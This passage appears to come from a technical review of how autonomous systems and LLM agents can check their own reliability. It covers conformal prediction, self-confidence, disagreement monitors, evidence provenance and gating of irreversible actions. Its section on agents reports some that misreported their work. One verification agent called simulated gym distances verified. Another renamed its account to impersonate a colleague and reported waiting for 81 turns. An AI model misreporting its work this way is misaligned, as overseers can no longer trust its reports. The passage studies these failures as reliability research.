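An altimeter produces one number, but a vehicle among people needs a world model, a stored description of the objects around it and their motion. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guarding AI components with simpler systems that engineers can verify, but acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car often needs AI itself to recognise other vehicles. Verifying the car's decisions doesn't solve this problem. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that can prove a machine never chooses an action it has classified as unsafe, but not that the classification is correct.

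In *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (2020), Susmit Jha, John Rushby and Natarajan Shankar proposed assuring the world model with an extended form of the innovation test. The software uses its world model to predict what the sensors, and the programs that interpret them, should report next. If the difference is small, the software makes a routine update to the model. If it is large, either the sensing has gone wrong or the world has changed unexpectedly, for example because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. Higher-level software then has to work out which, so that it can discard a faulty reading or revise the model to reflect a real change. At the cliff, Hakuto-R's software treated the reading as a sensing error and discarded it.

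Under the proposal, engineers can use conventional monitors to check that actions are safe if the world model is right, and use prediction errors as continuous evidence of whether it is right. This evidence is limited because a model can predict every reading correctly and still be wrong about something that no sensor can detect.

The kind of data compared also affects what a check can detect. In the Cruise crash, comparing predicted camera images with actual ones might have revealed something unexpected beside the car. A check that compared only lists of classified objects would have passed, because the software never classified the pedestrian's legs and the pedestrian would have been missing from both the predicted and the observed lists.

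## Detecting when a learned model's output is unreliable

A lander's software can check an altimeter reading against its own prediction, but most neural network outputs cannot be checked this way. If a network labels part of a satellite image as ice, the satellite has no correct label to compare it with and usually carries no other instrument that measures ice. Engineers therefore look for warning signs in the network's behaviour, such as how it divides probability among the possible answers or whether rewording a question changes the answer.

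### Asking a model how sure it is

The easiest indicator of reliability to obtain is the confidence score, between 0 and 1, that the model gives with each answer. It is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Neural networks are often overconfident, and their confidence scores tend to become less reliable in conditions unlike their training data.

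de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, tested three language models on ten faults that might occur out of contact, on machines ranging from minesweeping underwater vehicles to buoys on Saturn's moon Titan. Each model received a description of the fault, the communication delay and a fixed list of options, and had to choose one and state its confidence. The best model chose correctly in eight of the ten scenarios, and the others in six and five. Average confidence was 0.84 for correct decisions and 0.82 for wrong ones, so no confidence threshold would have separated them well.

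With only ten scenarios, the best model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. De Curtò and colleagues also tested a rule that always picked the most cautious option. It was wrong every time, which they take as evidence that the models add value. But because the most cautious option was never correct, the test cannot show whether a model would stop when it should. The models answered in about two seconds through a cloud service, which is weak evidence of how fast they would run on a spacecraft's own computer.

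### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's confidence without assuming that confidence is calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

In the KnowNo method, the language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The software presents all five as a lettered multiple-choice question and records the probability the model gives to each letter. Comparing single letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences, which tend to get lower probabilities simply because of their length.

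Before the robot starts work, people label the correct option in n example scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position k as its threshold, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up.

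With 400 scenarios and an error rate of 15%, k is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.70. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, both remain and the robot asks a person to choose. If the plastic bowl gets 0.90, it is the only option left and the robot goes ahead.

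The rule works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when all the scores are sorted together. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is 341/401, or about 85%, and in those cases the correct option is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model is poor, but the robot then keeps more options and asks for help more often.

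The 85% is an average over all the sets of 400 examples that engineers might have collected, so the rate for any one set could be lower. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, chosen so that 99% of such sets would give at least 85%. With 400 examples and a 15% error rate, the threshold is roughly the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but the model was given only some of them. The target success rate was 75%. With KnowNo, the robot planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. In a kitchen task, switching to a model that tended to choose the letters D and E raised the rate of requests for help from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at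 87%.

The guarantee covers only the choice between options, and it assumes that the robot describes the scene and people answer correctly. If the robot's vision software mistakes the metal bowl for a second plastic one, the model may select the wrong bowl with high confidence, so the robot doesn't request help.

### New conditions and late answers

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new case together would not change how likely the data are. A rover calibrated on rocky ground and then sent across dunes breaks this assumption. Successive steps of one task also break it, because each action affects what the robot sees next.

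Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, measured both problems with programs that follow written directions through photographed buildings. They tested six combinations of program and dataset. In five of them, calibrating on individual steps kept the correct option less often than the target rate. With one program, for example, the target was 90% of steps, but the correct option was kept at only 85.4%.

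Their alternative scores each whole route by its worst step, after adjusting for the program's confidence. In the same example, whole-route calibration raised the figure from 85.4% to 96.5%, but the average number of options left open grew from 2.6 to 6.7. Ren and colleagues had already used the lowest confidence in a plan in much the same way, and *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes language models for conformal robot planning, also scores a mission by its worst step.

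A rate of 96.5% per step is less reliable than it sounds, because one wrong turn can spoil a route of several steps. If errors were independent, a six-step route would keep the correct option at every step only about 81% of the time. Feliren and colleagues also tested this stricter standard, in which every step must keep the correct option. Results were within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average when the test routes came from the same buildings as the calibration routes, but five of the six combinations fell short when the test routes came from new buildings.

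Engineers can correct for new conditions by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble them. To do this, they need to estimate how the new conditions differ from the old. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this is hard in practice, particularly for high-dimensional data such as images.

A weak program can perform well by asking for help if the helper is good enough. In a simulation by Feliren and colleagues, one program completed 71% of routes alone, 91% when it asked for help about a third of the time, and 99% when it asked about two-thirds of the time. The simulated helper knew the whole building, never made a mistake and answered immediately.

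With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, a robot on Mars would wait at least 40 minutes for an answer. If it asked a question at 58% of steps, as in the toy food test, a ten-step task would involve about six questions and four hours of waiting, not counting the time people need to decide.

The wait also undermines the guarantee, because the calibration examples record which option was correct when the robot asked, but the robot acts 40 minutes later. By then sand may have slipped or a shadow may have crossed the route, and the best action may not be among the options the operator was given. The robot can repeat the calculation when the answer arrives and act only if the operator's choice is still among the options. If it isn't, the robot has to ask again and wait another 40 minutes.

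Engineers could instead calibrate on the option that turns out to be correct 40 minutes after the question is asked. The model would then have to predict how the scene will change as well as interpret it, so it would probably rule out fewer options.

Delay also weakens adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each result. The software keeps more options next time if the correct one was missing, and slightly fewer otherwise. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) studied the effect of late results in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. Suppose a machine makes one decision a minute, and a dust storm suddenly raises the rate at which it discards the correct option from 15% to 40%. With a 40-minute delay, it will make about 40 decisions before it can start to adjust, and about 16 of them will lack the correct option instead of the expected 6.

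El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the time over which past errors remain informative. By that measure, a 40-minute delay is short for dust that builds up on a lens over weeks, but too long for a shadow that passes in ten minutes. In their simulations, the ratio of the two explained performance well for one kind of changing error and less well for two others. They studied forecasts, which can always be checked against the eventual outcome, whereas a remote robot may never receive the correct answer unless people label its data later.

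### Machine self-confidence

Conformal prediction can show that a choice is ambiguous, but even when it leaves a robot only one option, the robot may be unable to carry it out. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues describe a broader method, machine self-confidence, in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024). In this method, a robot estimates how well it can do a task, judged by a standard that people set. Their main example is a delivery vehicle that must cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer. They divide self-confidence into five indicators.

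| Indicator | What it estimates | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether the software has turned the instructions into the right goal | An ambiguous instruction |
| Model and data validity | Whether the robot's model of the world fits what it observes | A pursuer that moves in unexpected ways |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning program has found a good plan | Too little time to compare routes |
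| Expected outcome | Whether the plan is likely to meet the standard | A distant goal and a tight deadline |
| Past experience | How similar tasks have gone | Earlier failures on the same roads |

Israelsen and colleagues explain in detail how to calculate only two of these. For the expected outcome, the robot simulates its plan many times and measures how often, and by how much, the results exceed or miss the standard. For solver quality, it compares its planning program with a slower, trusted one, using a statistical model to predict how well the trusted program would have done on the same task.

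The two indicators are more useful together. In one simulation, the planning program had not finished improving its plan, and every simulated delivery went badly. The outcome indicator correctly fell to its lowest value, −1, but could not show whether the task was too hard or the plan was poor. A low score for solver quality would suggest that the plan was poor, and the robot could then spend longer planning instead of giving up the delivery.

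Both calculations rely on the robot's own model of the world. If a rover's model leaves out soft sand, the rover may simulate a thousand safe crossings and report high confidence before getting stuck. The model-validity indicator is meant to detect such errors by comparing predictions with observations, but on a first visit there may be no observations to compare.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking a robot's predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. If a robot always predicts a 90% chance of success but succeeds only half the time, its score is 0.41. If it predicts 50%, its score improves to 0.25 because the prediction matches its success rate, although the robot is no more capable. The score requires known results, so engineers can use it to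 test the method beforehand or review it afterwards, but not to judge a prediction before the robot acts on it.

A robot can also update its self-confidence during a task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) tried a method for this in a simulated delivery in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*. The robot uses a fast statistical test, much like those engineers apply to sensors, to compare observations with predictions. It repeats the slower self-assessment only when the test indicates a need.

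User studies suggest that a robot's reports of its own confidence help people decide when to rely on it. In the online experiment in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), people supervised a robot navigating a grid and could switch between steering it themselves and letting it drive. When the robot reported its self-confidence before the task, people's trust matched its ability more closely and they performed better. The benefit might be smaller over a slow link, where an operator can still use the report to decide whether to assign a task but cannot easily take over halfway through.

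### The Attribute Reliability Monitor

A satellite that interprets images for months needs to detect when its model's performance starts to deteriorate. *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents* (Mousist, 2026) proposes the Attribute Reliability Monitor, which assesses each kind of output separately. If a damaged camera spoils the model's estimates of ice but not of water, the satellite can stop using the ice estimates and keep using the water estimates.

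Mousist tested the monitor on a small model that reads thermal satellite images and estimates how much of each one shows water, clouds, ice or snow, land, cloud shadow, and cloud shadow over water. The monitor asks the model to describe each image six times, with a differently worded prompt each time. It then compares all 15 pairs of answers and calculates their root-mean-square difference, which squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If five answers put ice at 30% of the image and one puts it at 60%, five pairs differ by 30 percentage points and ten do not differ at all. The disagreement is

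√(5 × 30² / 15) ≈ 17 points.

A single difficult image can produce a lot of disagreement, so the monitor looks for a lasting increase. It first measures the mean and standard deviation of the disagreement on clean images. For each later image, it calculates how many standard deviations the disagreement lies above that mean, subtracts an allowance of 0.25, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes 14.54.

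If disagreement stays one standard deviation above average, the total grows by 0.75 per image and the alarm comes at the 20th image. At half a standard deviation, it comes at the 59th. A steady increase of less than a quarter of a standard deviation never triggers it. Mousist used simulations with clean images to choose a threshold that would give about a 5% chance of any false alarm across all six classes over 675 images.

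Each test ran the monitor on 135 clean images and then on the same images five more times, with more damage each time. One test added vertical bands, similar to those from a camera with uneven detectors, and the other added blur. After an alarm for a class, the monitor disabled that class for the rest of the test. The table shows the average error in percentage points of image coverage. The monitor did not have access to this error.

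| Class | Error, clean images | Error, worst banding | Banding alarm | Error, worst blur | Blur alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice or snow | 2.68 | 20.31 | Yes | 2.45 | Yes |
| Land | 18.34 | 25.06 | Yes | 19.85 | Yes |
| Clouds | 12.82 | 14.99 | No | 13.41 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow | 4.82 | 6.53 | Yes | 5.32 | Yes |
| Water | 6.03 | 5.64 | No | 9.74 | Yes |
| Cloud shadow over water | 0.69 | 0.66 | No | 0.70 | No |

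The monitor caught the largest failure, in which banding raised the error for ice or snow from 2.68 to 20.31 points. Every class that it disabled in the banding test had become less accurate. But it missed the rise in cloud error from 12.82 to 14.99 points.

In the blur test, the monitor disabled five classes, four of which had become less accurate. It disabled the fifth, ice or snow, at the mildest level of blur, although the error for that class was slightly lower at the end of the test than at the start. Clouds triggered an alarm this time, although their error rose by only 0.59 points, about a quarter of the increase the monitor had missed under banding. The amount of disagreement was therefore a poor guide to the size of the error.

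Alarms can also come late. Under banding, the alarm for land came after about 430 damaged images. The monitor also detects only changes, so it treats the model's starting accuracy as normal, however poor. The estimates for land were already wrong by an average of 18 points on clean images.

The 135 test images overlapped and came from only 15 scenes, so they provide much less evidence than 135 separate images would. Reusing them also kept the landscape constant, whereas in orbit disagreement might rise because the satellite has reached a coastline that is hard to classify, even if its camera is working perfectly. Asking six questions per image takes roughly six times as much computing as asking one, which is a serious burden on a spacecraft's slow computer.

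### When models agree on a wrong answer

The monitor is one of several self-consistency checks, which rely on a model's correct answers staying the same, and its mistakes varying, when it answers again. SelfCheckGPT, another such check, asks a language model the same question several times and flags statements that change between answers as suspect. Mousist points out that these checks fail when the model makes the same mistake every time.

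This happened in the test of onboard decisions. At the less random setting, 98.9% of repeated answers matched the model's usual answer to that question, although the models were right in only 50% to 80% of scenarios. One model consistently chose to keep a Titan buoy's instruments running at full power despite a 10% power shortage, and a self-consistency check would have passed that decision.

Comparing different models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes. But models often learn from much of the same text and can lack the same facts, so they can make the same mistake. In another scenario, a swarm of tiny spacecraft near Jupiter had clocks that were drifting apart. Two of the three models chose to correct the clocks immediately, both with a confidence of 0.92. The right choice was to tolerate the drift, because correcting it would take eight minutes and lose more observing time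 than the correction was worth. de Curtò and colleagues recommend a majority vote between models, but here a vote would have chosen the wrong action.

When two models share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is less trustworthy. Suppose each model gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and about 6% of those shared answers are wrong. If half of each model's errors come from a cause that affects both, they agree on 82% of questions, but about 14% of the shared answers are wrong. An engineer who looked only at the rate of agreement would think the second pair more reliable.

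Agreement between models is better evidence when they have different information. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a system with three language-model agents. One keeps a record of the failed steps in a task, another records the successful steps, and the third records both. Each agent scores the possible plans and predicts how the others would score them, and the system prefers plans whose scores vary little between agents. This increased success by an average of 9.75% across six sets of test tasks.

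The system does not check directly whether a plan can work, and all three records come from the same attempt at the task. If the agents have not been told how long a clock correction takes and have not looked it up, all three records will lack that fact. de Curtò and colleagues suggest letting models look up a mission's operating figures before they decide, which would give them the missing fact.

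## Tracing an AI agent's conclusions back to evidence

Looking up a missing fact helps only if the agent then uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of 95 failed runs (72%), the agent already had evidence in the record that contradicted its error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs.

Researchers have developed checks on multi-step reasoning that require each belief to be traceable to an observation with a known source, time and quality. Something other than the reasoning model controls what enters the record.

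### Evidence that agents ignored

In 41 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence had reached an agent that never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but continued anyway. One verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was already available when the error occurred, so a check at that moment could have caught it.

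An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents tried a remedy in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four remedies removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so it got stuck again.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run outside the 95, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Waiting longer could not help, because the agent still believed it had asked the right person.

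The 95 runs all failed, so they can't show how often agents notice contrary evidence and recover. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks, from running simulations to identifying unknown chemicals, and did not limit their study to failures. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the reasoning traces, and revised a belief because a result refuted it in 26% of them.

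Those numbers probably overstate the problem today. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and agents ignored evidence most often (82%) in routine workflows, where many results need no comment. But the rate was still 60% in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model cannot fix this by itself. In their statistical analysis, that software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. But they compared only two common designs, and neither required the agent to link its beliefs to observations.

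*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tests the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which requires an AI agent to attach every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work proposed and tested hypotheses, but never stated a belief and updated it against the results. An agent following the protocol did all of these. It still chose its own starting probabilities, so a bad initial guess could lead to a wrong conclusion even if the record was complete.

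### Calculating after the diagnosis

An underwater vehicle beneath ice may have to diagnose a fault by itself. Halba, Cooper and Bellingham (2026), in *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery*, tested four language models on such a fault in 480 simulated trials. The fault moved the vehicle's centre of gravity forward, as happened on a real vehicle when a battery slid out of place. This makes the nose drop, and the elevator, the fin that controls pitch, has to compensate.

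If the centre of gravity moves 5 mm, the elevator can compensate and the vehicle should continue. If it moves 5 cm, the elevator reaches its 30-degree limit and the vehicle keeps diving, so it should release a weight and float up. Each model received the sensor readings and an engineering guide, ranked the possible causes, and decided whether to continue. The table combines the results for all versions of the guide and both phases of the dive.

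| Model | True cause among its top three | Correctly continued after the small shift | Correctly aborted after the large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 87% | 92% | 67% |
| nemotron | 68% | 5% | 90% |
| gemma4 | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 21% | 40% | 87% |

The three lower rows are smaller models that can run without a connection, as a vehicle out of contact would need. Of these, gpt-oss used equations most often, but frequently only after it had settled on a broken elevator as the cause. The readings contradicted that diagnosis, because the elevator's measured angle matched the commanded angle. The extra equations did not help because the model did not use them to test its diagnosis.

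Subtracting one angle from the other would have provided strong evidence against a jammed elevator. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of gap, in which an agent has the evidence but nobody has made the comparison needed to interpret it. Halba and colleagues recommend that ordinary control software make such comparisons and give the results to the model. They also recommend explicitly checking the evidence for and against each possible cause.

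A better diagnosis did not guarantee a better decision. Of the three smaller models, gpt-oss made the best decisions, but it found the true cause least often. The model that diagnosed best, gpt-5.5, wrongly continued in 20 of the 30 trials where the large shift happened during descent, when a lowered nose looks normal. Checking the evidence for a diagnosis therefore cannot replace checking the action. The study covers only one kind of fault, so the models could rank differently on other kinds.

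### Taking the record away from the model

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) proposes a design in which the language model helps investigate a fault but does not keep the record. The work, led from NASA's Ames Research Center, is meant for crews too far from Earth to get help in time. Its main example adapts a real false alarm.

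On 14 January 2015, an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia from the cooling system might be leaking into the cabin through a heat exchanger. Software shut off ventilation, and the crew took shelter in the Russian segment. Controllers on Earth did not see the other signs expected of a leak and traced the alarm to a false indication from a data-handling unit. Restarting the unit cleared the alarm, and air measurements found no ammonia. A crew on the way to Mars would have to do much of this work themselves.

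In the proposed design, a program called the triage state manager holds the official record. It stores the event that started the investigation, the possible causes and their ranking, the evidence, and a log that other parts of the system can add to but not delete from. The conversation between the model and the crew does not count as a record of the vehicle's condition, so a guess the model made ten minutes earlier cannot be treated as an established fact just because it appears there.

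Each evidence record contains the original image or reading and its source, measurement type, time, location, quality and provenance. Before the state manager accepts an item, separate software checks its format, origin, age and quality. For example, an ammonia reading from the correct module could still fail if the robot took it before the alarm.

The record also distinguishes between ammonia that has not been measured yet, a measurement that the robot tried and failed to make, and a working sensor that found none. A poorly written program might store all three as zero. Suppose a leak and a false alarm are equally likely, and the sensor detects 90% of real leaks and never gives a false positive. A measured negative lowers the chance of a leak from 50% to about 9%. A failed measurement normally leaves it at 50%, so storing the failure as "no ammonia" would make the module look much safer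 than the evidence supports.

The language model acts as an orchestrator. It talks to the crew, suggests the next measurement from a fixed list, and explains why the ranking has changed. It cannot edit the official record, set the confidence in a diagnosis, approve its own requests, steer the robot directly or carry out a critical action. It also cannot declare the problem solved without a validated measurement and the necessary approval.

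In the ammonia scenario, pre-approved software isolates the ventilation, and the crew moves to safety. The orchestrator asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noises, and the system stores both the original answers and a structured version. If nobody noticed anything, a leak is less likely, but the module stays isolated because a mistake could be deadly.

A flying robot already inside the module then receives a task that specifies the location, measurements, stopping conditions and time limit. It finds no ammonia near the heat exchanger. Separate diagnostics show that the data-handling unit is in an inconsistent state, so a false alarm becomes the most likely explanation. The crew approves a restart, which clears the alarm. The system still does not declare the module safe, because the robot measured the air in only one place. Declaring it safe requires an independent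 measurement of the cabin air and the crew's confirmation.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype and ran the whole sequence on the ground. A tabletop robot spoke to the crew, while a mobile robot drove to a mock equipment rack and photographed it. The ammonia reading was simulated. A vision model described the photograph, but the system kept the image as the primary evidence and labelled the description as derived from it.

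The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but the researchers measured no gain in diagnosis or human performance. They have not yet tested missing, delayed and conflicting evidence, the cases where the careful record should matter most.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to estimate which controls might have caught the errors in 95 failed agent runs. Provenance on stored facts was rated the most direct control in 20 of them, more than any other. Most of those 20 runs involved fabrications, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected, but nobody reran the agents with the rule in place. Provenance also helps less when an agent cites a real observation but misreads it.

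Sun and colleagues used a narrower form of provenance to sort coding records. Their method uses fixed rules instead of a language model and keeps the original text and location of each piece of evidence. A person or another model must still judge whether that evidence supports the agent's decision.

### When a claim passes for an observation

An evidence record can give false assurance if it accepts anything a tool returns. Suppose an agent investigating the ammonia alarm calls a tool named "risk expert", which is really a second language model. The tool returns "high risk of a leak", and the software stores this the same way it stores a sensor reading. The agent then cites the result as evidence, although nobody has measured anything new.

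Romanchuk and Bondar's *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) defines semantic laundering as a weakly supported claim gaining the status of an observation by passing through a trusted interface. To prevent it, the paper divides tools into three classes. Observers report on the outside world, computations transform existing observations by fixed rules, and generators produce new claims. In their scheme, software may treat the output of observers and computations as observations, but not the output of generators, which include language models.

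Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, with no experiments. They assume that the software treats an agent's statements and a tool's results as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets model-written claims affect which other claims count as established. They prove that such software cannot rule out circular justification, because one model's claim can gain support from another's without any new observation. The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. It identifies a real design flaw but cannot show how often the flaw causes mistakes.

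Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that using one language model to judge another is unsound in such a system, however capable the judge. This is convincing if the judge's output itself becomes the evidence. But a judge can also identify an observation that the agent overlooked. That observation is already in the record, so the judge's output need not be added as an observation. Wang and colleagues thought that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of their 95 failed runs.

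Model output can be more than weak evidence. If a network correctly identifies ice in 95 of 100 suitable test images, its answer about a similar new image is evidence of whether that image shows ice. The strength of that evidence depends on the test results and on how closely the new image resembles the test images, and a fluent explanation from the same network does not increase it.

In another respect, the three classes are too lenient. Romanchuk and Bondar class a database query as an observer, but an agent may have written its own guess into the database earlier. The query would then return that guess labelled as an observation. Each stored item therefore needs its own provenance record, in addition to the tool's label.

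### Counting independent sources

Even a real observation can be wrong, so a machine may need several before it acts. He and Yu (2026), in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, count the physically independent sources that support a conclusion and ignore how many models agree with it. They have implemented this for cloud services and databases, but not for vehicles.

Suppose a database's main server stops responding. The software should promote a backup if the server has crashed, but if a network fault has only cut it off, the server may still be working, and promoting the backup would leave two main servers making conflicting changes. The software can send an ordinary query, check the server through a separate management connection, and look up whether the server has renewed its claim to be in charge, each by a different physical path. If five models all cite the same unanswered query,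 the software counts them as one source.

The rule requires k complete arguments that share no source. If no more than k − 1 sources are wrong, at least one argument rests entirely on correct readings. If the rules of inference are also sound, its conclusion is true. Suppose one argument uses sources A and B, another uses B and C, and a third uses A and C. The three arguments differ, but any two share a source, so the software counts only one independent argument.

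To guard against ambiguity, a second rule has the software keep each listed explanation until k independent sources have ruled it out, and act only if the action is safe under every explanation that remains. Otherwise, the software takes a measurement that does not affect the system, or refers the case to a person. In the ammonia alarm example, the software could close the ventilation, which is safe whether or not there is a leak, but could not reopen it while a leak remained possible.

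Requiring more sources before an agent acts lowers the risk of error but blocks the action more often when sources are unavailable. Suppose three sources are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, and each can support the conclusion alone. At least two are wrong at the same time in about one in 3,400 cases, and all three in one in a million. If each source is also unavailable 5% of the time, a rule that requires all three blocks the action in 14% of cases, while a rule that requires any two blocks it in less than 1%.

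An early version of He and Yu's system allowed none of the unsafe actions in 40 test cases, but it also blocked all 19 repairs that it should have allowed. Part of the fix was to let the software take further measurements when the evidence was ambiguous.

He and Yu then tested the revised system with live language models on 36 incidents, repeated under several arrangements. In 465 runs where the system's assumptions held, it allowed no unsafe action. These runs repeated the same 31 incidents 15 times, and the researchers had written and labelled the incidents themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than 465 independent successes would be. A single model with all the data was as safe as teams of five and completed nearly as many repairs, 43 of a possible 45 compared with the teams' 45.

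On a real database cluster, the system correctly avoided promoting a backup when a network fault left the main server running but unreachable by ordinary queries. It promoted a backup after a clean crash. He and Yu acknowledge that conventional software reading the same three signals would have made the same decision after the crash, and that the database's own safeguards already prevented two main servers from running at once.

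### Who checks the checker

A machine can draw a wrong conclusion from accurate, independent observations if the way it interprets them no longer fits the conditions. For example, an undersea vehicle that has entered a strong current might still judge its progress using a plan written for still water. Wetzk proposes Epi-Logic for such cases, but it is still a concept with eight untested hypotheses.

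In Epi-Logic, engineers write down the conditions under which an interpretation applies, such as a maximum current. A separate monitor checks these conditions using at least one signal that the agent neither produces nor passes on. As doubts grow, the monitor restricts the agent in stages, first issuing a warning, then requiring human approval for important actions, and finally stopping the agent completely.

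Wetzk argues that checking the conditions can be easier than doing the agent's task. A program can test twenty written conditions in a fixed time, while it may become clear only later whether the agent's plan was correct. But the program checks only the conditions that engineers wrote down. If they forgot the current, every condition can pass while the vehicle drifts off course.

The monitor can also be wrong, and a second monitor added to check it would need checking too. Wetzk concedes that logic does not end this regress. Epi-Logic ends it by having people review alarms and changes to the monitor afterwards and remain accountable for critical decisions. That review may come too late if the machine is out of contact.

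On a remote machine, the chain of evidence can end in sensors and programs that engineers test before the mission. They can expose an ammonia sensor to known concentrations of the gas and measure how often it errs, and they can test a program that compares two elevator angles over the full range of both. But a language model accepts almost any text, so even a large test covers a tiny part of its possible inputs. Ending the chain in parts with known error rates doesn't give certainty, but it is much better than relying on one model to confirm another's conclusions.

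He and Yu's results show the limits of this reply. Their system uses digital signatures to prove which instrument sent a reading, but a faulty instrument can still sign a false reading. In 75 further runs, He and Yu deliberately broke one of the system's assumptions, for example by including an unsound rule or leaving out the true explanation, and the system allowed 47 unsafe actions.

Another experiment shows how a bad rule can stay hidden. In 20 repetitions of a set of incidents, a language model completed 60 of 80 possible repairs and failed on the rest because it left out steps of the argument. When a simple program filled in the missing steps, all 80 succeeded. But one incident contained an unsound rule. The model had avoided using it in all 20 repetitions, whereas the program applied it every time, and the system allowed the unsafe action all 20 times. The system had been protected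 earlier only because the model happened to avoid the rule. In a later test, two other models applied the rule without the program's help.

Tests before a mission also reveal little about conditions that engineers did not expect. A machine can repeat some of these tests during the mission. The robot in the ammonia scenario could first expose its sensor to a sealed sample of the gas, and if the sensor did not respond, the system would not rely on a negative reading. Finding a cause missing from the engineers' list is harder. Adding "none of these" to the list would let the software stop when the evidence fits no known cause, but it would not help when the evidence fits a listed cause that is wrong.

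## Requiring verified evidence before irreversible actions

Huang and colleagues, whose simulated lunar robot supplied the delay figures for the Moon, propose setting the standard of evidence by whether the robot can undo the action. A robot that verified every belief before every move would spend much of its time measuring, but if it trusted all its guesses, it would eventually break something it could not repair. Driving to a shelf where a listed spare part turns out to be missing wastes a few minutes, whereas pulling a module out of a unit that still has power permanently ruins the connector.

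The method, called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), uses a planner to propose steps and a separate program, the executor, to determine which ones go ahead. The planner is a language model in the main tests. The executor's safety does not depend on the planner being right about anything.

### Known, false or undecided

The executor keeps a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "this breaker is closed", and marks each one true, false or undecided. In the repair missions, the list has 355 facts. At the start, the executor fills in only what engineers trust, such as the surveyed positions of the equipment. The planner receives the inventory as a set of likely values, but the executor does not treat these values as known, and nothing the planner writes can change the list.

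Only measurements can change the executor's record of facts. Some measurements are separate steps, such as reading a serial plate. Others follow a physical action, when the executor compares sensor data with the intended effects and marks each effect as verified, refuted or unverified. For example, if the robot puts a crate on a stand outside its camera's view, the result is unverified, and the executor marks the fact as undecided even if it was previously known.

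Two rules determine whether an action may start:

- A reversible action may start unless the executor knows that one of its preconditions is false.
- An irreversible action may start only if the executor knows that all its preconditions are true.

The rules differ only when a fact is undecided. The robot may test such a fact once by trying a reversible action. If the attempt fails, the executor requires a measurement before it allows another reversible action that depends on the same fact.

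In the simulated outpost, an action is irreversible if the rover cannot undo it by itself, even if a human crew could repair the result. The two irreversible actions are removing a module from a powered unit and handing over cargo at its destination, where a lock holds it in place.

### Finding the cheapest measurements

When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the executor searches for the set of measurements that settles them all in the least time. If measurement i takes cᵢ seconds and must start by time wᵢ, the executor minimises

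c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

on the condition that the measurements together cover every undecided precondition and that each starts by its deadline:

t + (time taken by the earlier measurements) ≤ wᵢ,

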